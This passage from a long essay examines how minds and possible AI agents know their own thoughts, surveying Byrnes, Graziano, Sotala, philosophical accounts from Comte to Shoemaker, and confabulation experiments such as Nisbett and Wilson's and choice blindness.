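However, the updating rule has no term for whether a thought is true. S(homework) gains value from the pleasant thought that follows it even if the agent has spent the last ten minutes looking out of the window. Prediction may correct the mistake, since an agent that has not been doing its homework will be surprised by the empty page. But value also affects which thoughts get attention. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes accepts that people often stop thinking about an unpleasant possibility when they ought to be planning to prevent it. Likewise, an agent that associates S(lemonade) with a broken resolution might go to the fridge several times a day and seldom notice that it is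 thinking about lemonade.

### From valued thoughts to intentions

Byrnes also explains intention in terms of prediction and reward. He first distinguishes two ways of having an action in mind. Someone can think about the results of standing up, such as the effort and the empty chair, or they can have in mind the action programme itself, which is the pattern of signals that would make their muscles do it. If that programme is active and has positive valence, they stand up.

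Let A be an action programme and S(A) the thought that this programme is in awareness. S(A) tends to bring A to mind, and if S(A) has positive valence, some of that valence passes to A. A fraction of a second later, A is active with positive valence, and the action happens. Byrnes identifies S(A) with the intention to do A immediately.

When someone blurts something out, A happens without S(A) coming first, perhaps because S(A) would have been unattractive. This would explain why people are more likely to do something intentionally if it fits their self-image. S(A) gets part of its valence from that self-image, but A can have positive valence without it.

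Byrnes finds that the sequence fits his own experience of wiggling his fingers. He also cites the meditation teacher Daniel Ingram, who describes noticing the intention to breathe before the breath. These reports are weak support because the series aims to explain why people describe their minds as they do, so its theory should at least match a few such descriptions. A successful prediction about people's reports that nobody would have made without the theory would be stronger support.

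The brain also learns that S(A) often comes just before A, and it turns this sequence into another concept, D(A), or deciding to do A. It can then apply D(A) when part of the evidence is missing, just as someone who sees a friend's head appear over a hill assumes that the rest of the friend is underneath. Byrnes imagines being so absorbed in writing code that he types a word without any self-reflective thought. He thinks he would say yes if someone asked him afterwards whether he had decided to type it.

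That answer would be an understandable confabulation, because the brain has filled in the usual cause of the action, which is present most of the time. The agent at the fridge may likewise remember deciding to have lemonade when its hand went to the can without any decision. This weakens the hope that a learned self-model will make self-reports reliable, because the learning that lets the agent recognise its real intentions also lets it supply imaginary ones.

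### Modelling attention in order to control it

Michael Graziano, a Princeton neuroscientist whose book *Rethinking Consciousness* (2019) influenced Byrnes, gives a different reason for an agent to model its own thinking. Attention is the brain's deeper processing of some signals at the expense of others. Graziano's attention schema theory holds that the brain uses a simplified model of its attention to help control it. He compares this model with the body schema, the brain's running estimate of where the limbs are and how they are moving. The brain can direct its attention without representing neurons or the competition between their signals, just as a person can reach for a cup without knowing anything about muscle fibres.

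Suppose the agent is trying to write a letter, but its attention keeps drifting to the lemonade in the fridge. Without a model of its attention, it might not respond until it is in the kitchen. With one, it can notice that its attention is on the lemonade, predict that its attention will stay there, and bring it back to the letter. To do this, the agent needs to know what its attention is on and how hard it will be to move, but not which heuristic is causing the drift.

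The schema leaves out all the machinery of attention, so an agent that relies on it will seem to itself to have an invisible power to take hold of things with its mind. Graziano thinks this is why people are convinced that they have a non-physical awareness. Whether or not the theory explains consciousness, it shows how an agent might track its attention well and still describe it very badly.

Byrnes regards Graziano's main thesis as close to his own, but thinks they disagree about where the model comes from. As Byrnes reads him, Graziano believes evolution specifically built awareness to give the brain feedback about attention, as it built another brain area to give feedback about movement. Byrnes thinks a general learning process produces the model during a person's life. Graziano has not endorsed this description of his view.

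The difference matters for whether self-knowledge needs a dedicated mechanism, though perhaps less than it seems to. Evolution might have set aside a place in the brain for the attention schema, but it couldn't have built in knowledge of particular objects such as lemonade, so the agent would still have to learn which of its internal states go with which objects of attention. A dedicated mechanism might make that learning quicker or more reliable.

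### Learning about one's own representations

The psychologist Axel Cleeremans, following Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, distinguishes between knowledge that is *in* a system and knowledge that is *for* it. The health heuristic's information about sugar is in the agent at the fridge because it affects what the agent does, but it is not yet for the agent if the planner can't consult it or recognise it as something the agent knows.

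In *The Radical Plasticity Thesis* (2011), Cleeremans proposes that the brain crosses this gap by continually learning about itself. It learns to predict how its actions will affect the world and other people, and how activity in one brain region will affect activity in others. In doing so, it forms new representations that describe the ones it already has. One might indicate, for instance, that a representation of lemonade is active and how strong or stable it is. Cleeremans holds that these new representations are themselves unconscious, so his account doesn't need a further level to observe them.

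The second half of the thesis is that the agent must also learn to care about its states, which means learning to prefer some of them to others. Cleeremans offers this as an account of conscious experience, but the point about caring is useful even if that account is set aside. A brain has an enormous number of internal states, and most differences between them don't affect how things go for the agent. Reward could direct its learning towards the differences that do. An agent whose thoughts about lemonade tend to end in bad nights has a reason to learn to recognise those thoughts, but it may never learn to recognise the state that helps it see the edge of the fridge door.

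Researchers have built small networks to test ideas of this kind. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), for example, proposes that a network trained to predict its own internal states will make those states simpler and easier to predict. If so, self-prediction would put some pressure on the learned parts to become readable, a pressure Ruthenis thought they would not face.

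### A workspace that can hold its own history

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others later developed it into a theory of the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel and compete to place information in a workspace that holds very little. The information that gets in becomes available to all the processes, so they can work on the same thing. Researchers have since looked for similar structure in language models.

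Kaj Sotala uses this theory in *Subagents, introspective awareness, and blending* (2019) to explain how a system could be aware of something without knowing that it was. He imagines a robot whose workspace contains one fact at each of five steps: it is raining, its battery is low, there are protesters outside, its battery is low, and it is now recharging. At the first step, all the robot's subsystems receive the information about the rain. At the fifth, the robot has no record that it ever thought about rain, unless one of the subsystems happened to keep one.

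Suppose one subsystem keeps a record of earlier thoughts. At the sixth step, it can put "at time 1, there was the thought that it's raining outside" into the workspace. The other subsystems then receive the earlier thought as a thought. Sotala, following the meditation book *The Mind Illuminated*, calls this a moment of introspective awareness.

Another of his examples shows why the extra words matter. If the workspace contains only "it's raining outside", the robot treats this as a fact. If it contains "sensor 62 is reporting that it's raining outside", a second subsystem can add that sensor 62 is reliable 38% of the time, and a third can conclude that the chance of rain is 38%. (A careful robot would also consider how often it rains.) Similarly, someone angry with a friend may simply see the friend as a horrible person. Once they recognise this as a thought that came with the anger, they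 can begin to doubt it.

Sotala found this useful on his walks. When he started checking what had been in his mind a second earlier, he noticed many thoughts that he would normally have forgotten by the time he got home. He was annoyed at how many of them were useless brooding, and he thinks the annoyance helped him brood less. In his terms, the summaries had made a habit of thought available to the processes that decide what to do.

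Sotala describes a system made of many parts, but in his account a dedicated subsystem produces these summaries, which puts him closer to Ruthenis than to Byrnes. Learning still matters, because the subsystem usually tracks only the mental states that seem important, and it improves with practice. Sotala cites the psychologist Susan Blackmore, who had her students ask themselves many times a day whether they were conscious now. At first they were unsure whether they had been conscious just before they asked. With practice, they said, they could extend the feeling of being conscious to a minute or two.

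Blackmore concludes that there was no stream of consciousness before the question, and that the brain makes one up in reply. Sotala thinks the students had been aware of things all along but had no summaries of that awareness. The students' reports fit both explanations. To decide between them, an experimenter would need evidence, other than the student's answer, of what was in the student's mind before the question.

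### What prediction, control and value contribute

Prediction provides most of the detail in a self-model. Reward may come only a few times a day, but the agent can check its predictions at every moment. Prediction also favours accuracy, because an agent that mistakes a thought about lemonade for one about water will wrongly expect its hand to go to the tap. But a good predictive model could include all this detail without the agent ever stopping to think about its own mind.

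The need to control its thoughts gives the agent a reason to use the model while it is acting. A record of yesterday's thoughts can improve predictions, but to move its attention from lemonade back to a letter, the agent has to know that it is thinking about lemonade now. This also suggests that the model should leave out most detail, since a complete description of the agent's brain would be far too slow to help.

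Value affects when the agent thinks about its own thoughts and which of them it notices. This can reduce accuracy, as with the flattering thought about homework, but it can also improve it. If noticing a craving lets the agent resist it and sleep well, the noticing should gain some value from the good night's sleep, even if it is unpleasant at the time.

The delay makes this harder to learn. With a discount of 0.9 at each step, a result worth 1 that comes ten steps later adds only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the value of noticing the craving. If noticing it also causes immediate discomfort with a value of −0.5, the total is about −0.15, and the agent will tend to avoid noticing it. The agent would get better at noticing its thoughts if the benefit came sooner or the discomfort were smaller. That may be one reason meditation teachers tell people to observe their thoughts without judging them.

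### A useful self-model may be false

Learning favours useful models, which need not be true. Byrnes gives the example of the Spinning Dancer, an animated silhouette that people see as a woman turning in three dimensions, some clockwise and others anticlockwise. Nothing on the screen is turning, since the picture is a flat pattern of changing pixels, but the brain's interpretation predicts that pattern well.

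He thinks self-models contain inventions of the same kind. In *The Active Self*, the third post of his series, he argues that most people's self-models include a self that causes their decisions. People with dissociative identity disorder have more than one such self in their models, and in some people who report a spiritual awakening it disappears. If that's right, people can function with very different models of their own minds, and those models can't all be correct.

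But an agent can correctly identify its current thought even if it misunderstands what thoughts are. Someone who believes that awareness is a ghostly container may still correctly report being aware of an apple, so Graziano's point about the schema's omissions doesn't show that reports of current thoughts are unreliable. The invented decision to type a word is stronger evidence that they are unreliable, because the self-model included a particular thought that never occurred.

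There is also little evidence that the brain works as Byrnes describes. When a reader asked how anyone could tell whether the series was true, Byrnes replied that he seldom has several plausible hypotheses and struggles to find even one, because what he knows about brains, algorithms and everyday life rules out nearly all of them. That is a reason to take any remaining hypothesis seriously, but someone with fewer fixed opinions about the brain will rule out fewer hypotheses.

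### Predicting behaviour without detecting thoughts

The argument from prediction also has a gap, because an agent could become very good at predicting its own behaviour without ever representing what it is thinking. Suppose we change the kitchen example so that the agent nearly always thinks of lemonade in the afternoon and seldom in the morning. A world model that used only the time of day would then be right 88% of the time about whether the agent will open the fridge. Detecting the thought would raise this to 90%, so predictive learning would only weakly favour detecting it.

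Detecting its own thoughts therefore helps an agent make predictions only where other evidence is insufficient. These are also the cases in which the agent could know more than an observer who had watched it for years. An agent with regular habits and a simple life might learn almost everything about itself from evidence that an observer would also have. If an agent often had thoughts it did not act on, observers would have much less evidence of them, but those thoughts would also matter less for predicting its behaviour.

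The predictive part of the agent can't detect a thought without some access to it, even where detecting it would help. A reader asked Byrnes whether the brain's learning process receives the current thought as something to predict or has to infer it from its effects on the senses. Byrnes declined to answer, partly because he doesn't know the whole answer and partly because it might help someone build a dangerous AI. Whether the process he describes would produce introspection depends largely on the answer. If the brain has to infer S(lemonade) from what it sees the agent doing, the resulting report fails Lindsey's internality criterion.

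If instead the activity that makes up the thought reaches the predictor directly, the agent has an internal route to its own thoughts. In a broad sense it also has a feedback loop, since its thinking is fed back to it as something to learn from. Byrnes and Ruthenis would then disagree mainly about whether the loop has to be special. A brain with dense connections between its regions might get such a loop with almost no extra machinery. An agent whose predictor received only input from cameras and microphones could know its thoughts only by their effects, however much it learned.

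## Philosophical accounts of how a thinker knows what it is thinking

In the nineteenth century, the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued that no mind can observe its own thinking. A thinker would have to split in two, with one half reasoning while the other watched. Because the same organ would have to do both, Comte called such observation an illusion. He allowed that people can observe their passions, which he assigned to other organs, although a strong passion leaves little room for calm observation. He also mocked the advice that observers should clear their minds of all intellectual work before studying them, since this would leave no thinking to observe.

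William James, who quotes the passage in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), suspected that Comte was thinking of scholastic doctrines about the soul and knew little of the newer psychology. *Comte and Psychology* likewise holds that Comte had a very specific kind of psychology in mind. But Comte's point about the single organ applies generally, and it explains why the summaries in Ruthenis's loop always arrive slightly late.

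John Stuart Mill replied that people can study a thought through memory, the moment after they have it. James agreed that people do this in practice, but he sided with Comte in principle, since a feeling must already be past before anyone can name or judge it. When someone says "I feel tired", their current state is that of saying so, and saying it has slightly weakened the tiredness. James also argued that having a feeling is not enough to know it, because otherwise babies would have infallible knowledge of their own minds.

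Mill therefore claims that we can know only the thought just before the present one, much as Steven Byrnes does. This knowledge relies on memory, so it is open to memory's ordinary errors. James asks who can be sure of the order of very rapid feelings, or of the motive for many of their actions. The only safeguard he offers is to check each observation against everything else one learns.

Something also has to record the thought as a thought, and philosophers disagree about what does this, or whether anything needs to.

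### A scanner inside the mind

Comte's objection does not apply if one part of the mind can monitor another. In 1968 David Armstrong described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain". According to *Introspection* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he stressed that the scan and its target are distinct states. A pain, for example, is distinct from the awareness of it and normally causes that awareness. Philosophers call this kind of account *inner sense*.

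Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose a simple version in *Reading One's Own Mind*. They picture the mind as containing a "belief box" and a "desire box". A representation is in the desire box if it does what desires do, such as prompting plans to bring something about. A Monitoring Mechanism copies a representation from either box, adds "I believe that" or "I desire that" to the front, and stores the result as a new belief. If the agent's desire box contains "there is lemonade in my hand", its belief box soon contains "I desire that there is lemonade in my hand". They remark in a later book, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, that such a mechanism would be trivial to implement. The prefix it adds is close to the label that would let Ruthenis's planner recognise its current goal as a goal.

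They support the proposal with the everyday observation that people can sit still and say what they are thinking about or how they just solved a problem. Psychologists have checked some of these reports. In one study, people had to say whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. They reported running through a stretch of the alphabet, which an observer could hardly have inferred from their behavior, and their reaction times correlated with the number of letters they reported.

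Alvin Goldman objected that Nichols and Stich do not explain how the mechanism distinguishes a desire from a belief. A state is a desire mostly because of what it would cause in various circumstances, and a copy of the words "there is lemonade in my hand" doesn't include that information. The boxes don't provide it either, because Nichols and Stich use them only to represent those causal roles and don't claim that all desires share a place in the brain. Goldman also asked how the mechanism could detect the strength of a desire.

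An agent trained by reward could answer the question about strength more easily than the question about kind, because Ruthenis's shared channel already carries the strengths. The sweet-drink heuristic is not a stored sentence about lemonade, so the inner-sense mechanism would have nothing to copy. But the agent's current plan does exist as a representation, so inner sense could work well for the thought of fetching the can and hardly at all for the habit behind it.

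### Reading oneself as one reads other people

Peter Carruthers (2011) denies that people have a scanner for their beliefs, desires and decisions. He thinks people use a single "mindreading" faculty to work out both their own thoughts and other people's. This faculty has only sensory material to interpret. Some of this material is available to anyone, such as the person's behaviour, and some is private, such as their inner speech and mental images. The agent at the fridge hears itself say inwardly "a cold lemonade would be nice" and attributes a desire to itself, just as it would attribute one to its sister if she said the same thing aloud.

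Because Carruthers's theory lets people interpret this private material, the argument about people sitting still does not refute it. That argument works against the view that people infer their thoughts from outward behaviour alone, which Nichols and Stich mock. Someone silently running through the alphabet has a series of inner sounds to interpret, so the accurate reports about R and P fit both theories.

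Carruthers relies mainly on evidence of confabulation, such as people misreporting their own opinion after freely writing an essay against it. Defenders of inner sense, such as Nichols and Stich, can answer that people use both inner sense and interpretation, and go wrong when they use interpretation. Carruthers replies that nobody has explained when people use which method, and that many of the mistakes concern ordinary thoughts that people should have been attending to. It is reasonable to ask for that explanation, but inner sense could exist even if nobody yet knows exactly when it fails.

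He also explains why people never feel that they are interpreting their own thoughts. He suggests that the mindreading faculty uses two assumptions as shortcuts: anyone who thinks they are in a mental state is in it, and anyone who thinks they are not in it is not. A listener may stop to consider what another person meant by an ambiguous remark, but the shortcuts suppress this doubt when people interpret their own inner speech, so they accept their first interpretation. If he is right, people would feel certain about their own thoughts even when they were wrong, so this certainty would not be evidence of direct access.

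One philosopher who replied to Carruthers doubted that inner speech could justify conclusions about what one thinks. Someone who inwardly hears "university fees should not be raised" can conclude that they believe it only if they have grounds for thinking that their inner sentences usually match their beliefs. They could apparently confirm this only by knowing their beliefs in some other way. A learning agent may avoid this problem by checking its interpretations against what it does next. If "a cold lemonade would be nice" usually comes before a trip to the fridge, the agent can learn what the sentence indicates without inspecting the desire. Philosophers dispute whether this kind of reliability is enough for knowledge, and the same dispute applies to knowledge of other people.

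Some people report having thoughts without words or images. If they are right, these thoughts are harder to fit into this account, because the faculty has no inner sound or picture to interpret. *How we know our own minds* (Bownds, 2008) includes the abstract of a draft article that examines this "unsymbolized thinking" among other alleged evidence.

Carruthers accepts that people can introspect inner speech and imagery. On his theory, the agent could know directly that it was picturing a can of lemonade, but it would have to rely on interpretation to know whether it was planning to drink the lemonade or just remembering an advertisement.

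### Answering by looking at the world

Gareth Evans noticed that people often answer questions about their minds by thinking about the world rather than about their minds. Someone asked whether they think there will be a third world war considers the state of the world, just as they would if asked whether there will be one. *Self-Knowledge*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that philosophers call this *transparency* because the person looks "through" the belief to what it is about.

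The philosopher Alex Byrne (not to be confused with Steven Byrnes) treats the step from judging that *p* to concluding "I believe that *p*" as an inference. This is a bad form of argument in general, because many things are true that a given person doesn't believe. But anyone who makes the inference has judged that *p*, so the conclusion is true. It also works only for one's own beliefs, since I can't learn what you believe by judging that war is likely. A rational agent could thus have privileged access to its beliefs without an internal scanner or any evidence about itself.

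Richard Moran puts more weight on the agent's role in deciding what it thinks. Someone who asks what they think about a matter is often still making up their mind, and their answer is more a commitment than a discovery.

The transparent method works less well for desires. To answer "Do I want this lemonade?", the agent asks whether the lemonade would be good, on the principle that people normally want what is good. It may consider the sugar and the bad night to come, decide that the lemonade would not be good, and conclude that it doesn't want any, even though its hand is already on the can. Or it may decide that a cold drink would be good on such a hot day, take the lemonade, and cite the heat as its reason, when what moved it was the habit of accepting whatever a host has bought. Thinking about the drink doesn't bring up this habit, which is a fact about the agent. Reward can build the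 habit without making it depend on what the agent thinks of lemonade.

Moran recognises that people sometimes learn about an attitude only from evidence, as when a patient comes to accept a therapist's account of their resentment. He thinks something is missing in such cases, because the patient can attribute the attitude to themselves but can't avow it. This may also describe the agent's relation to its habit, but the agent still needs evidence to find out about the habit.

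Sometimes a self-description can instead lead the agent to conform to it. Victoria McGeer compares self-knowledge to a driver's knowledge of where the car is going, which is better than a passenger's because the driver can make the car go there. If the agent tells its sister that it has given up lemonade, her expectations may help to make this true. How often this works depends on how strong the old heuristic is, which the agent doesn't learn by making the announcement.

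Transparency also does not explain how the agent knows its current thought. The lemonade is equally cold, sweet and bad for sleep whether or not the agent is thinking about it, so no fact about the lemonade can show whether the agent has it in mind.

### Thoughts that make themselves true

Tyler Burge's account works best for current thoughts. He points out that someone who thinks "I am thinking that writing requires concentration" is thereby thinking that writing requires concentration. The judgement contains the thought it is about, so it can't be false, and the thinker needs neither evidence nor an inner scanner. Descartes's "I am thinking" is the most famous judgement of this kind.

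Burge's account is compatible with James's rule that no state is its own object while it is present, though the two may appear to conflict. James was describing how naming a feeling replaces it with something else, and Burge's account requires only that the content survive the change. Byrnes's example of a thought that is always false, "I am now thinking only about the apple", becomes true if the agent leaves out "only".

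A thinker can have this certainty, however, without detecting anything that was already there. Someone who says inwardly, "I am saying to myself in inner speech: 'blu-bob'", is correct because saying it makes it true. Likewise, the agent whose planner is busy with lemonade can truly think "I am thinking that water is wet" while remaining unaware of the lemonade. Paul Boghossian accepts that Burge's examples verify themselves but points out that most self-knowledge does not work this way. For example, judging that one wants lemonade does not create the desire.

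What the agent learns therefore depends on where it gets the ending of the sentence "I am thinking that ...". If the ending comes from the lemonade plan, the agent learns something from the judgement about what it was already doing. The plan must then somehow produce the judgement, and inner-sense theorists were trying to describe how. If the ending comes from somewhere else, the judgement is still infallible, but the agent has learned nothing about its plan. Similarly, a language model that writes "I am thinking about lemonade" may make the sentence true just by writing it, without learning anything about what it was already doing.

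### Whether an agent could be blind to its own beliefs

If a scanner in the mind detects beliefs, the scanner could presumably break while the beliefs stayed intact. Sydney Shoemaker called the resulting condition *self-blindness*. A self-blind person would be rational, have beliefs, and understand what beliefs are, but could discover their own beliefs only as other people do, by studying the person's words and actions.

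Shoemaker argued that a rational person who understands belief cannot be self-blind, that is, able to learn what he believes only by watching himself. A supposedly self-blind man who believes it is raining will say that it is raining when asked about the weather. If he is then asked whether he *believes* it is raining, he will say yes, because he can see that it would be absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". He will do the same for every belief he is willing to assert, and he will use his beliefs about his beliefs in cooperating and arguing with others. Shoemaker concluded that the man has ordinary self-knowledge, since nothing distinguishes him from someone who has it.

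Shoemaker therefore held that a belief and the awareness of it are not fully separate states. He speculated that their physical bases in the brain overlap, so that one may contain the other. A defender of inner sense can reject this conclusion, because the man's answers show only that he has some way of knowing his beliefs without watching himself. He could be using transparency even though his scanner is broken.

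The argument applies to part of an agent built from heuristics. If the planner can read "there is lemonade in the fridge" in the world model, and the agent has the concept of belief, it would be irrational for the agent to assert that there is lemonade and deny believing it. A little reasoning is enough for the agent to conclude correctly that it believes there is lemonade, and this needs hardly any extra machinery.

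Shoemaker's argument does not apply to heuristics, because an agent can follow a heuristic without having anything to assert. It would be odd for the agent to say "I drink whatever my host has bought, but I have no idea that I do", but "He drinks whatever his host has bought, and has no idea that he does" may be true of it. The agent makes no logical error while the habit operates unnoticed. The argument also assumes a single rational subject who revises each belief in light of the others, whereas heuristics compete by strength and need not respond to reasons. The more of an agent's behaviour comes from such habits, the more of itself it can be unaware of while reasoning perfectly well about everything else.

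### Whether introspection needs a persisting subject

François Kammerer and Keith Frankish try to define introspection broadly enough to cover animals and machines. On their definition, a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control what it is doing. It doesn't have to represent them *as* mental states. They don't count a scientist who works out her own beliefs from brain scans as introspecting. Comsa and Shanahan's lightweight definition is similar.

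Daria Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that this leaves out the subject who introspects. She says introspection requires a subject that persists, held together by memories, lasting beliefs and desires, and the right causal links between them. A language model processes each step of a conversation separately, possibly in different data centres, and the steps are connected by a text that it rereads each time. She compares the character it plays to the narrator of a fictional diary, who isn't introspecting no matter how detailed the diary is.

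Zakharova anticipates the reply that a subject might exist for only a moment and still introspect during it. The reply seems right about knowing a current thought. If James is correct, the agent at the fridge has to last long enough to have the thought and then register it, which might take a second. It would have to last far longer to know that it has liked lemonade since childhood.

Zakharova's next argument doesn't depend on how long the subject lasts. Someone who feels hungry can be wrong about whether the feeling is hunger, but can't sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" Philosophers call this *immunity to error through misidentification*. Zakharova contrasts it with Comsa and Shanahan's temperature test, where the text that the model judged could have come from another model, so one can sensibly ask whose temperature it reveals. She gives the example of a person who writes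 a paragraph about elephants and then judges from its style whether its writer was anxious, which they could do in the same way if someone else had written it.

This is a strong objection to counting the temperature test as introspection. But on the account of immunity that she describes as the most widely accepted, a judgement is immune because of the kind of information it is based on. If that information could only be about oneself, one cannot mistake someone else for oneself. A feedback loop that carried only the agent's own thoughts would meet this condition. Her argument therefore counts against self-reports based on text, but leaves open whether a model could have such an internal channel.

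Finally, Zakharova describes a heating system that monitors and regulates itself. Its thermostats track room temperatures, adjust one another and send updates to the owner's phone, yet nobody would say the system introspects. Kammerer and Frankish can reply that room temperatures are not mental states. Zakharova answers that the same monitoring process could then track either temperatures or mental states, so introspection would not be a distinctive kind of process. A stricter definition could exclude the thermostats by requiring the system to represent a thought as a thought, as Lindsey's last criterion does. This definition still wouldn't require a subject that persists for years.

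### Marking a thought as one's own

An agent that registers "someone here is thinking about lemonade" learns little about its own thoughts until it recognises that someone as itself. John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. In *The roots of self-awareness*, Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis pose the same problem for a robot called JP-B4, which is leaking oil and should take itself to the repair shop.

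Giving the robot the word "I" is not enough. Suppose it has a rule for finding any robot that leaks, grabbing it and towing it to be repaired. If it now forms the belief "I am leaking oil", it may go off in search of a robot named I. Anderson and Perlis conclude that a token in the robot's memory is a self-representation only under three conditions:

- JP-B4 uses the token to represent something.
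- The token represents JP-B4.
- Whenever JP-B4 acts on whatever the token names, it acts on JP-B4.

The last condition gives the token a role in motivating action. The description "the only bearded philosopher in the market" may pick out Perry, but an intention to stop that man would not make Perry stop his own cart unless he already knew he was that man.

The robot also needs a way to store information under the right token. It can't begin by recognising itself, because that would already require the token. Anderson and Perlis use the sensors in its joints. These measure the position of only JP-B4's own limbs, so the designer can have their readings stored automatically under JP-B4's self-token, and the robot never has to work out whose arm it is. The way its parts are connected gives it something like immunity to misidentification, without an inner subject to do the identifying.

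The same arrangement could work for thoughts. If the loop that returns the agent's thoughts files them under the token that its control of attention acts on, "thinking about lemonade" can lead the agent to return its attention to the letter it was writing. Reward might teach the agent which token to use, because if it tried to redirect someone else's attention, its own would stay on the lemonade.

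Anderson and Perlis also imagine a team of rescue robots with direct access to one another's perceptions. If the robots don't record which of them holds each belief, JP-B4 may stand still to avoid a tiger that only KQ-C5 has seen, and be hit by a train. The robots would no longer have a channel that carried only one robot's states, so each would need labels to tell its own states from the others'.

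### When the parts of a mind report to each other

Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, take such connections further with an example adapted from a science fiction novel, in which a computer called Aleph orbits a planet and stays in constant contact with 200 robots on the surface. There are 201 minds if Aleph and the robots exchange only limited signals that each must process for itself, and one mind if the signals are so fast and direct that it hardly matters where the processing happens. They focus on the arrangements in between, where they think there is no definite number of minds.

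Suppose Aleph checks whether one robot still represents a field of flowers as 60% blue. This is introspection if Aleph is one mind and communication if it is 201 minds. In the intermediate case, it is not definitely either. Schwitzgebel and Nelson deny that there must be a precise point at which many minds become one, as there is when water freezes. They argue that adding connections one at a time need not produce any sudden change in how the system works, let alone one at exactly the right place. Their argument assumes that connections make something a single mind. A reader who thinks each conscious subject is sharply distinct from every other will not grant this.

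Schwitzgebel and Nelson's robots settle some conflicts much as Ruthenis's heuristics do. If a robot's own plan to pick one flower has a strength of 3.4 and Aleph's plan to pick another has a strength of 2.6, the robot's plan wins. The planner that presents an imagined drink to its heuristics and records their responses also resembles Aleph questioning its robots. People would normally call the planner's test introspection, or at least self-examination, because it happens inside one skull, but Schwitzgebel and Nelson hold that the speed and directness of the connections matter more than whether they are in the same skull.

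They add that a larger mind might introspect by having the smaller minds inside it report to one another. It could then represent that 75% of one platoon sees the field as 70% blue while the rest sees it as 60% blue, and perhaps it would feel this disagreement as ambivalence. An agent whose heuristics pull it both towards the lemonade and away from it might similarly learn that it is ambivalent.

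## Experiments on whether people know their own values and rules of choice

When someone says they took the lemonade because the day was hot, they are making a claim about what caused their choice. To check that claim, a psychologist needs evidence other than the person's word. One method is to change a detail of the situation and see whether people choose differently. Another is to record many choices by one person and work out which considerations would produce them. Experiments using the first method have mostly suggested that people don't know their own reasons, while the best recent experiment using the second suggests that they know them well.

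### Causes that people leave out

Nisbett and Wilson concluded in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices and judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

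In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence a later task. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never offered them as an explanation, and instead said that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

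Some of those explanations may have been right. If 10% of students would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of those who gave it after learning the pairs would have done so without them, and the experimenters couldn't tell which half. When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some answers nobody agreed, and for one answer the number who agreed was more than twice the number the pairs had probably influenced.

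People also reported influences that the experimenters could not find. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. A version without the description of the baby's messy crib moved students just as much, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the passage's impact.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own responses by judging which causes are plausible. A messy crib sounds like a reason to be emotionally moved, but the position of stockings on a table doesn't sound like a reason to prefer them. If this explanation is correct, people should be right about themselves whenever the plausible cause is the real one, and an outsider should be right just as often.

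Nisbett and Bellows used a job application to test whether people know what influences their judgements. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Women who read the application judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then said how each detail had affected each judgement. Observers who had not read the application guessed the effects from a short description of each detail.

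For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation, and the observers' guesses correlated at 0.98. For the other judgements, the readers' reports correlated with the real effects at between −0.31 and 0.14, and the observers did no better or worse. From this Nisbett and Wilson drew a stricter test of awareness. To pass this test of privileged access, people's reports must be more accurate than those of observers who know only the general situation.

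However, the study was poorly suited to detecting whether a woman knew her own reactions. Each woman read only one version of the application, so nobody could calculate how much the spilled coffee had affected her in particular. The correlations compare average reports with average effects across only five details. A woman who was unusually put off by clumsiness, and knew it, would have looked less accurate than one who repeated what most people would say.

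Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other limits. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Some people may have denied an influence because admitting it would have sounded silly. The studies also don't rule out that people could report such causes accurately, for example if a researcher interrupted them during a choice or coached them in what to attend to.

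### Explanations without access

A clear case of confabulation comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. Each half receives what the eyes see on the opposite side, and the left half usually controls speech. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half of one patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

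The part of his brain that produced this answer had no information about the snow, but the shovel was in plain view, and information about it was enough for a fluent and sensible explanation. An agent could therefore explain its taste for lemonade just as fluently even if nothing connected its sweet-drink heuristic with its speech. But surgery had removed this patient's access, so the case doesn't show how often people with intact brains do the same thing.

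In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues produced a similar effect in ordinary people, which they called choice blindness. Participants look at two faces and say which is more attractive. The experimenters then give them the picture they chose and ask them to justify the choice, but on some trials they give them the rejected picture instead. People often miss the switch and explain why the face they had rejected is more attractive. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* notes that researchers have found the same effect with economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgements.

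The participants must be inventing at least part of these justifications, since they can hardly have chosen a face for features it doesn't have. But they may have known their reason while choosing and forgotten it along with the face. Choice blindness is therefore better evidence that people's later explanations are unreliable than that people don't know their reasons when they choose.

### Skill that practice does not put into words

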